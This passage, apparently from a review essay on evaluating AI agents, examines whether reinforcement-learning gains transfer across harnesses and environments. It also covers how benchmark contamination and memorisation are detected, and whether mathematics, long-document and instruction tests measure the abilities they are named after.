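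A test can change the harness while keeping the task the same. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into five parts: the standing instructions, the tools, the format of results, the handling of earlier messages and the prescribed order of work. Using three versions of each part gives 3^5 = 243 harnesses. The distance between two harnesses is the number of parts in which they differ, from 0 to 5. Numerical measures of distance like this are rare, but this one counts a renamed tool and a completely different workflow as equally large changes.

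Bai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in one harness, on general tasks in a folder of files. On new tasks of that kind, it scored 59.8 in the training harness, an average of 48.1 in 18 others, and 46.0 in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial harness. Before training, it had scored 34.8 in the 18 and 37.6 in Claude Code, so training helped everywhere, but least in Claude Code, the least familiar harness. When they spread the training over 18 harnesses, none of which were in the test, the three scores were 59.6, 58.6 and 49.6. Training in more harnesses removed nearly all of the drop in score within the family of 243 harnesses, and about a quarter of the drop in Claude Code.

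The loss can be far larger. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared three models for repairing software. OpenSWE-32B solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in, 54.9% in a second harness and 3.6% in a third, Kimi-CLI. Another model produced only malformed commands outside its own harness. Peng and colleagues' own model, trained on examples from two harnesses, still solved 45.0% in Kimi-CLI. OpenSWE-32B's score fell by 26.2 percentage points on faults in other programming languages, less than half its drop in Kimi-CLI on the original faults. A low score in an unfamiliar harness may therefore be weak evidence about whether a model can do the work.

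Task length is difficult to isolate. Xi and colleagues sorted their tasks by success, not length, though the hard ones may also take more steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures length directly, as the number of turns a model can carry out, but warns that success on its simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent has many more possible actions. A clean test of transfer to longer tasks would keep the tools and the kind of step fixed and vary only the number of steps.

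### Disjoint tasks and disjoint environments

Liu and colleagues give the distinction between in-domain and cross-domain tests a formal definition. Let T_i be the set of tasks in environment i. For an in-domain test, the experimenter splits each set into two parts that share no task:

T_i = T_i(train) ∪ T_i(test), with T_i(train) ∩ T_i(test) = ∅

For a cross-domain test, the experimenter splits the list of environments instead. If I(train) contains the environments used in training and I(test) those used in the test, then

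I(train) ∩ I(test) = ∅

The hard requests in WebShop are an in-domain test, because WebShop is used for both training and testing. The second condition excludes overlap between training and test environments, but someone still has to judge how different the environments are. Two shopping sites could count as two environments and satisfy the condition, although Liu and colleagues treat a move from one shop to another as in-domain. The condition also doesn't specify whether the same tasks in a new harness make a new environment.

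Their experiment used four text-based environments: WebShop; Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck; ALFWorld, which simulates household chores; and SciWorld, which simulates a science laboratory. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in one environment and tested it in the other three. Each run lasted 150 training steps, and each score is an average over the last four saved copies of the model from each of three runs with different random seeds.

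The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had almost no room to fall. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and some model-generated attempts from ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the resulting success rates in per cent, with in-domain scores in bold.

| RL training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
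|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prepared model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every in-domain score rose, and all twelve held-out scores fell. In a second set of runs, which started from a model that had received a little RL in WebShop and no SFT, four of six held-out scores fell, one from 34.4% to 15.0%, and the other two rose by 1.5 percentage points or less.

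ALFWorld and SciWorld look the most alike of the four, since in both the agent walks between rooms, opens things and moves objects. Success in SciWorld fell to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld and to 13.0% after training on the Sokoban puzzle. Liu and colleagues describe this as stronger generalisation from Sokoban, but success fell in both cases, and it fell less after training in WebShop than after either. The difference between Sokoban and ALFWorld also did not hold when they doubled the Sokoban training. This raised Sokoban's in-domain gain to 68.4 pp, compared with ALFWorld's 60.6 pp, but success in SciWorld dropped to 9.7%. It is safer to conclude that ALFWorld's resemblance to SciWorld did not protect against the loss in performance there.

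Xi and colleagues found more transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in one of five environments at a time, and 15 of the 20 held-out scores rose. The average gain was only 3.4 points on held-out environments, compared with 41.5 in-domain. Training on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. They attribute this to similarity, since both environments reward precise queries and picking the relevant facts out of long results. The two studies differ in their models, starting points and environments, any of which could explain why they disagree about the usual direction of the effect.

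This kind of similarity depends on what the agent has to do, so it may not be obvious from a quick look at the two environments. It can also lower the agent's performance. BabyAI, a simple grid world, lists the available actions at every step. After training there, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had come to depend on the list. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Since the same pair of environments produced a large loss in one model and a large gain in another, the distance between them cannot depend on the environments alone.

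### Richer states, harder plans and earlier training

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that would explain the damage better than resemblance does, and they propose two. State information richness is the amount of information the agent has to process at each step, which they measure by the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions. To measure it, they had the prepared model attempt each environment 128 times and averaged the number of steps, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum.

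| Environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Rank total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The last column sums each training environment's ranks on the three held-out tests. Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which are high or fairly high on both properties, harmed performance on these tests the least. ALFWorld has short states, and WebShop needs little planning.

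Four environments are too few to establish a pattern with two explanatory properties, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. The measures are also rough. Sokoban's average of 44 steps mostly reflects how often the prepared model failed, because it solved only about 14% of the puzzles, and failed attempts, at 50 steps each, account for about 43 of the 44. Sokoban's states are long partly because Liu and colleagues wrote out the coordinates of every wall after the model had failed to learn from a more compact grid.

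An intervention gives better evidence, because it changes one property and leaves the rest of the environment the same. In half of the training attempts, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as dusty sponges in ALFWorld, advertisements in WebShop and rubble outside the walls in Sokoban. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same. Of 15 held-out scores, 11 were higher than after ordinary training, one was the same and three were lower. The prepared model benefited most after training in WebShop, where its success rate in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the added details and 17.0% without them. The details usually made training less harmful to held-out performance, but this was the only one of the 15 scores to exceed its level before RL.

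Letting the model reason in text before each action also preserved some skills. The prepared model succeeded in WebShop 1.0% of the time after training in ALFWorld without such reasoning, compared with 30.5% after training with it.

The SFT that Liu and colleagues used to prepare the model resembles mid-training, a stage that some developers place between pre-training and RL. Its effect shows when starting models with and without it are compared. After RL on Sokoban, success in WebShop fell by 56% in relative terms for the model without SFT, and by 11% for the model whose SFT had included WebShop. After RL in WebShop, success on Sokoban, which was not in the SFT data, barely changed for the model without SFT (12.5% to 12.8%) but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for the model with it. RL in another environment therefore did less harm to the skills that SFT had covered and more harm to one it had not.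 A record of only the RL and test environments would be the same for both models and would not show this difference in earlier training.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer applies RL only to programming tasks and the model's mathematics score rises. The mathematics test lies outside the RL domain, but the gain could still come from better use of what the model learned in pre-training, where mathematics is plentiful. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, reports strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, and attributes it to their heavy presence in pre-training data. It reports little benefit for abstract logic, which is rarer in that data. A higher mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do on subjects that were rare in pre-training. A higher abstract logic score would be more informative.

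A mathematics problem that the agent solves by writing a program is harder to classify as inside or outside the training domain. The subject is new, but the agent writes code, runs it and reads the output exactly as it did in training. The stronger models in Cheng and colleagues' comparison often worked this way. The test is fair if the claim is that programming practice helps a model get mathematical work done. If the claim is about mathematical reasoning, the tester should also test the model without code execution, since any gain that remains cannot come from running programs. Even then, the model may write out a program and predict its output, as Qwen2.5-Math did.

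If a developer has not published the training data for a leading commercial model, outsiders cannot compare a test with the tasks the model was trained on. Choosing a test that seems remote from programming doesn't help much, because developers now also buy and build environments for office work.

The model may also have trained in the harness used for the test. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands among the harnesses used in that model's RL, so an evaluator who chose one of these popular products as an unfamiliar harness would still be testing inside the training domain. *MiMo-V2.6* instead describes training in many simplified harnesses built by the model's developers, partly because commercial ones steer the model with so many instructions. A reader can tell the two cases apart only because both developers described their training.

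In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained in a single harness, ZeroClaw, gained 4.6 points in Codex, which it had never used. A second copy, trained in three harnesses including Codex, gained 20.3 points there. An evaluator who did not know which harnesses were used in training could mistake the larger gain for exceptional generalisation. Writing new test problems after the model's release doesn't prevent this mistake, because the model may still have practised on thousands of similar ones.

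### One training stage and the whole model

Peng and colleagues could call Kimi-CLI unseen because they knew which harnesses had supplied the training examples for all three models. But all three were built on Qwen models, and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, publishes the weights but not the full training data. Kimi-CLI was not part of the training that other researchers added, but it is unknown whether the original Qwen models had been trained on anything like it.

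An experiment can show the effect of additional training even when the model's earlier training is unknown. The experimenter gives one copy of the model the additional training, leaves another copy unchanged, and tests both on tasks that the additional training did not contain. Both copies had the same earlier training, so if the trained copy does better, and the experimenter has ruled out chance and other differences, the additional training improved performance on tasks outside it. The stronger claim that the model can do kinds of work it has never practised requires the tasks to lie outside the earlier training as well, which nobody can show without knowing what that training included.

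Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a test can be held out from RL without being new to the model. WebShop counts as held out when the RL takes place in Sokoban, but both starting models had already trained on WebShop. The WebShop score therefore measures how well the model retained a practised skill, not how it would perform in a shopping environment it had never seen.

For a commercial model, outsiders usually know neither H nor S. Comparing two successive releases does not reproduce the experiment, because the newer one may have trained on the kind of task being tested. The developer could make the narrower claim checkable by publishing the list of environments used in the added stage or letting an independent evaluator inspect it.

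## Memorisation: how tests exclude remembered and looked-up answers

A model can do well on a test far from its training domain by remembering the answers or, if it has internet access, by looking them up. Researchers call both contamination. The second premise of the argument for general ability is that neither explains the score.

### What a model may have stored or found

A model has memorised an answer if it can reproduce the solution to a particular problem, such as the exact lines that fixed a bug in a public software project. Its success on that problem is not evidence that it could solve a new one. If most of the gain on a test comes from memorised answers, the claim of generalisation fails for that test.

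A model may have memorised a method for a family of problems rather than the answers to individual ones. People learn much of their mathematics this way, and such a model can solve new problems in the family. Its success is still evidence of generalisation, but only to new problems of a familiar type.

Models also learn the conventions of a test, such as how it lays out questions and what form of answer it accepts. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 when given the bare problems and 50.6% when given the same problems in the official chat format. Training that only accustomed the model to the chat format could therefore raise the lower score by over 20 percentage points. That gain would be useful to people who use the format, but it would not be evidence of greater mathematical ability.

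If an agent finds the answer to a test question online, its success shows that it can search, but not that it could have solved the problem. Looking up a formula or a medical guideline is different. People do this in ordinary work, so a claim about what models can do with a computer can fairly include it.

Common safeguards exclude some of these explanations and leave others open.

| Safeguard | Stored answer | Stored problem type | Test conventions | Answer found during the test |
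|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data for overlap | Excludes exact copies | No | No | No |
| Canary string | Only if developers filter for it | No | No | No |
| Problems newer than the training data | Yes | No | No | Only until answers appear online |
| Private test set | While it stays secret | No | Only if its format is new | While it stays secret |
| Altered problems | Mostly | Only if the method changes | No | Mostly |
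| Removing necessary information | Reveals some cases | No | No | No |

### Looking for copies in the training data

A developer can search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in a test, then remove the matching documents. This catches exact copies but misses translations, paraphrases and discussions of a solution that never quote the question. Outsiders usually can't run this search because they don't have the training data.

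A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training data. It works only if developers look for it, and a copy of a question on a forum will usually lack the string. It also offers little protection when the problems come from public sources that existed before the benchmark.

A tester who has no access to the training data can give a model the beginning of a problem and see whether it writes the rest word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports this test for several mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed exactly when given the first 60%.

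| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model is very unlikely to reproduce the ends of more than half the MATH-500 problems unless it has seen them. The zeros on the newer tests support this explanation. But a low rate does not show that a model is free of contamination. Qwen3-14B has a far lower rate on MATH-500 than Qwen3-14B-Base, even though it is the post-trained version of that model and so had the same pre-training. Post-training may have made the model less likely to continue a question, without removing what it had memorised.

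A model can have seen a question without knowing its answer. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reached the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's rate was 2.0%. A high MATH-500 score is therefore weak evidence that this model can solve problems it has not seen. It also scored much lower on complete LiveMathBench problems (7.0%) than on complete MATH-500 problems, but the LiveMathBench problems may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

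### Removing information the task should require

Tests of software repair allow a similar check. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file 76% of the time.

Some of those answers could be sensible guesses. From a report about how a program checks usernames, a model could guess a file name like "validators", and it may know the layout of a popular project without having seen the particular fault. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 245 tasks from well-known projects outside the benchmark, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, and the best accuracy was 53%. The gap of 23 percentage points is better evidence of memorisation than the 76% accuracy on the benchmark, though file names may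 also be easier to guess in some projects than in others.

They also removed whole functions from files and asked models to fill them in without a specification. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' output matched the real solution on SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more direct evidence. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. These examples show that contamination reached models from three leading developers, but not how many of each model's successes depended on it.

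Flawed problems can also reveal memorisation, when a model supplies details that the description leaves out. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious faults, such as tests that demanded details missing from the description. One hidden test for the Django project required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for, so a programmer who didn't know about it could write a sensible repair and still fail. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name at around version 4.1.

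GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (6.0 percentage points, from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, but memorisation could still easily change which of two leading models scores higher, since such models often differ by only a few points. It is less likely to explain how a model reaches 80%.

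### New and private problems

If a problem is written after a developer has finished collecting a model's training data, the model can't have memorised its answer, but later models may have trained on it. AIME 2025 was new to the Qwen2.5 models, but all seven models in Cheng and colleagues' comparison came out after the February 2025 competition, so their training data could have included its problems. When Qwen3 models were given the first 60% of each AIME 2025 problem, they failed to complete any of them. This is reassuring, but the test didn't cover the later Qwen3 releases that Cheng and colleagues used, or the other five models.

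New problems can still be of a familiar type. *Reasoning or Memorization?* describes a program that builds arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so that no answer can have been in the training data. After RL with correct rewards on 700 such expressions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on 300 others of the same length. This is good evidence that the model learned more than stored answers, but only within one narrow type of problem.

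A new test may also be harder than the old one. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 software tasks newer than the model. This gap of nearly 30 percentage points reflects a difference in difficulty as well as any effect of memorisation. An older approach was to make the new test as similar to the original as possible. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a 2024 re-creation of a school mathematics benchmark, on which accuracy fell by up to 8%.

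Test makers can keep their problems private, which excludes both remembered and looked-up answers as long as nobody leaks the problems. But outsiders then can't check whether the problems are sound. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the problems to its developer's servers, so secrecy also depends on how the developer handles them. OpenAI recommends writing tasks privately and password-protecting any that are published, but notes that private writing and expert grading take a lot of resources.

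In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to use another public benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI retracted this advice on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, with some tests rejecting correct work and others accepting incomplete work. A benchmark with little contamination can therefore still be untrustworthy.

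### Altered problems

A tester can change a known problem so that the memorised answer is wrong. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-Guided Interventions* (Hong, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem about a merchant who can buy jewellery for $5,000 or electronic gadgets for $8,000. An adviser expects the jewellery to rise in value by 2.5% and the gadgets by 1.2%. The task is to find the merchant's profit from the better plan.

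The jewellery would earn 2.5% of $5,000, or $125, and the gadgets 1.2% of $8,000, or $96, so the answer is $125. If the tester lowers the jewellery's rise to 1.5%, the jewellery would earn only $75, so the gadgets become the better choice and the answer is $96. A model that still answers $125 may have recalled the original solution. A model that answers $75 may have copied the original choice of jewellery and redone only the multiplication. Either model would have answered the original problem correctly.

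Hong and colleagues make a larger change by replacing 2.5% with x%. The jewellery then earns 50x dollars, so the full answer is 50x dollars when x > 1.92 and $96 otherwise. This version requires the model to treat two cases separately, so a model might solve the original without remembering or looking up the answer and still fail here.

A score drop therefore shows dependence on the original problem only if the altered version is equally difficult. With the 1.5% version, the steps stay the same, so a drop does show this dependence. With the x% version, a drop could come from memorisation, the extra difficulty or both. For this reason, Hong and colleagues separate changes to a problem's logic from changes to its presentation. If the score does not drop, stored answers probably do not explain the result, but the model may still be able to solve only that type of problem.

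Models often did poorly on early tests of this kind. Hong and colleagues found large drops in performance in 2024, though their 216 altered mathematics problems came from only five originals. GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to the conditions of elementary problems cut leading models' scores by more than half. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

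Chen and colleagues tested newer models by altering the software projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the description of each fault, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did. Tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code worked as before and still contained the fault. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

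| Model | Original | Reworded description only | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | not tested | not tested | 42.3 |

Gemini's success rate fell the most, by 14.4 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. The other models' rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. DeepSeek kept 92% of its original success rate and GPT-5.4-mini kept 76%, so familiar details helped these models but don't explain most of their success.

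New names could make a project harder to understand, even for a programmer who had never seen the original. In one example, "Query" became "Ledger" throughout the code. Chen and colleagues checked for this effect on the 110 newer tasks, where GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% (19 tasks) both with and without the changes. This suggests that the changes do not make tasks much harder in themselves. But losing the same share of successes as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer tasks solved, and chance variation could hide a loss that small.

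The experiment also cannot distinguish a memorised fix from general familiarity with a project. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but it submitted the same repair. Across the benchmark, over 80% of the extra actions by GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek were to find and examine code. A programmer who knows Django would also work faster with the familiar names. This knowledge is useful, but the same model may do worse on a company's private code, so its benchmark score supports a narrower claim about its ability.

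### Answers found during the test

A benchmark that is clean at publication can become contaminated later, as people discuss its questions online where agents can find them. This risk is especially relevant to code environments, because an agent that can install software over a network can often reach other websites too.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web over many turns, on six sets of medical and biological questions. They checked whether the pages it read contained both the question and its answer. The table shows how often this happened alongside the agent's scores, all in per cent.

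| Test | Questions with answer found | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |

When the agent found the answer to a question, it usually used that answer. On MedMCQA, its accuracy rose from 19% just before it found the answer to 79% just after, though turns where it had not yet answered counted as wrong. It eventually got about 95% of these questions right. If it would otherwise have answered them correctly at its usual rate without search, finding the answers added about 5 percentage points to its accuracy, roughly a third of the total gain from searching.

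The detection method identified 23 of 2,450 MedXpertQA questions for which the agent had found the answer. The agent got 17 of them right. Even if it would have got all 17 wrong without finding the answers, they account for only 0.7 percentage points of a 12.2-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as useful medical information or found answers that the method missed. In a check on Medbullets, the method detected 83% of the cases that people had identified.

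Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those where no benchmark-related link appeared. The two groups may differ in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most 2 percentage points.

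Exposure to answers also doesn't always raise a score by much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Comparing scores with and without search therefore gives a better idea of how much copying could have mattered than counting contaminated pages, which shows only how often an agent could have copied.

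*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes a more controlled comparison, in which the tester supplies the correct answer in one attempt and a matched wrong answer in another. Any effect of merely receiving extra text should appear in both attempts, so if the score rises only with the correct answer, the agent is using that answer. This shows whether an agent uses an available answer, but not how often it would find one in an ordinary test.

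### How well the sandbox experiment guards against this

Cheng and colleagues gave models internet access only in sandbox mode, so answers found online would make the sandbox look more useful than it was. To guard against this, they reworded the test problems and read a sample of the models' trajectories, the records of their commands and results.

Rewording a problem makes an exact match less likely, but an agent can still search for its names, quantities or ideas. Wang and colleagues' agent faced a similar obstacle when some websites listed the answer options in a different order. This misled the agent at first, but it sometimes corrected itself within a turn or two. Rewording may also do little to stop a model recalling what it has memorised. It had almost no effect on the software scores in Chen and colleagues' experiment, although the models could still recognise the code. In mathematics,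 the wording makes up more of what a model could recognise.

Reading trajectories catches looked-up answers better than remembered ones, because a search leaves a record. The chance of catching at least one copied answer follows the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of attempts that were copied and k is the number of trajectories read.

GPT-5 gained 10.1 pp in mathematics. If copying explained all of this gain, at least about 10% of its attempts would contain a copied answer, and a reader of 30 random attempts would have a 96% chance of seeing one. If only 1% of attempts contained one, the chance would be 26%, but copying could add no more than about 1 pp. Reading a modest sample of attempts for each model and subject can therefore rule out copying as the main cause of a large gain, but not of a small one.

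Reading a model's solutions cannot reliably detect memorised answers, because the model may write a convincing derivation of a result it already remembers. This matters less when comparing its scores with and without a computer, since it has the same memory in both cases. Memorised answers would tend to raise both scores and leave less room for the computer to improve them.

The pattern of gains also counts against copying as the main explanation. Instruction-following tasks have no single answer to look up, and the models rarely used outside resources on long documents. On the biomedical questions, which came from MedXpertQA, the average score fell even though some answers can be found by searching. In mathematics, the answers to AIME 2025 are easy to find online, but the models spent much of their time on computation.

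Cheng and colleagues' count of outside resources cannot show whether models looked up answers because it combines web requests with software installation. A second run without general internet access would be more informative. A local store of software packages would still let models install the tools they needed. Restricting agents to reputable websites would be less reliable. Wang and colleagues found no leaked MedQA answers with Valyu, a research agent that appears to rely on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, but the leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test whose questions come from PubMed articles.

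## Mathematics, long documents and instructions: what the scores measure

The third premise of the argument for general ability is that the scores measure what they appear to measure. This can be false even when a model has neither remembered the answer nor looked it up, because it can get the right answer without using the ability the test is named after.

Psychologists call this construct validity. A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical ability, and a test is valid if its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on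 tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the last two ideas to mathematics. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate with each other to some degree, and more strongly than with scores on tests of something else.

There is some evidence of such a difference between mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks (170) but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index (164 against 167). If mathematics tests measured only programming skill, one would expect the same model to lead both.

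What a test measures also depends on the conditions. A page of long multiplications tests arithmetic if pupils work by hand, but mostly careful typing if they have calculators. Similarly, a benchmark may measure an ability well in text-only mode but poorly in sandbox mode, where the model has a code environment. This matters for three of the tests that Cheng and colleagues used as evidence of general ability: AIME 2025 for mathematics, AA-LCR for long documents and IFBench for instruction following.

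### AIME 2025 and answers found by search

AIME 2025 contains the 30 problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Cheng and colleagues gave each model every problem 16 times and averaged the results. A program called Math-Verify checked only the final answers, not the working.

A typical problem asks for the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

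9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

b + 7 must divide 56. It is at least 17, so it can only be 28 or 56, which makes b either 21 or 49 and the sum 70.

A program of a few lines also gets 70, by trying every base up to 10,000. Whoever writes it has to know what a base is but doesn't need to find the equation above, which is the mathematical idea in the problem. The program also doesn't rule out bases above 10,000. Both solutions get the same score. The competition bans calculators, so human entrants have to find the idea.

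A search this simple can't solve every problem, and writing a correct program for a problem takes some mathematical understanding. Engineers and scientists solve many problems by writing programs. The sandbox score is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a model can get mathematical answers with a computer, but a higher score in sandbox mode than in text-only mode is not evidence that the model's derivations are better.

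AIME 2025 also leaves leading models little room to improve. On the *AIME 2025 Benchmark* leaderboard, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.2 ranks first with 99.0%, followed by GPT-5 Codex with 98.7%. The test remains useful for small models such as Qwen3-4B, which scored 46.0% in text-only mode.

### Mathematics tests that resist shortcuts

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be much harder. Its top level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each problem condenses several weeks of research into a question whose answer a program can check. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) recounts the test's history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). When Tier 4 was released, AI models had together solved only three of the problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions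 that were correct but not properly justified. The best score was about 5%.

Epoch revised the test in June 2026, correcting 12 problems and removing seven, which left 43. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. The score does not measure how a model solves a problem, but the mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

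In this test, every model can run Python with libraries for algebra, number theory and scientific computing, and each run may last up to 30 seconds, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That limit restricts brute-force searches but still allows a great deal of calculation. Since every model gets the same tool, the scores fairly compare how well models do mathematics with a computer, but they don't measure how well any model would do without one.

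Requiring a proof removes the shortcut of finding the answer by calculation alone. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, taken from a collection of problems that Paul Erdős posed or made popular. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It may spend up to $300 and 72 hours on a problem, and it has a command line, Python and a computer algebra system. It can use these to test many cases, but it gets no credit for numerical evidence. A separate program checks that the proof addresses exactly the stated conjecture, without added assumptions or changed definitions.

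GPT-6 Astra scored 3% (two problems), and the other four models scored 0%. Bloom selected the problems for their difficulty and interest from those still open after AI systems had solved several famous ones, so the scores do not measure how well the models prove ordinary theorems.

A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument needs. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability. They describe an alternative, the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not published. Thirty expert referees read 39 proofs written in ordinary language by four AI systems, and proofs for 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. This avoids the difficulty with Lean, but experts have to grade the proofs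 of every new system.

An experimenter would learn little from either test with a model like Qwen3-4B, because it would probably score close to zero before and after any training. To find out whether practice in a code environment improves the model's reasoning, the experimenter would need proof problems at about the level of AIME.

### AA-LCR: reading documents or searching them

AA-LCR stands for Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's prompt and its own output. The test has 100 questions about 30 sets of documents, with an average of 99,325 tokens per set (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Sixty-three of the questions are about company reports, and the rest are about material such as government consultations, legal documents and academic papers.

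Undergraduates wrote the questions and kept only those that three weaker models got wrong. Each answer requires information from more than one document and some reasoning, since no document states it directly. Human testers typically got 40–60% right on their first attempt, and at least one person answered each question correctly. Cheng and colleagues ran each question four times and had another language model, Qwen3-235B, judge whether each answer matched the reference.

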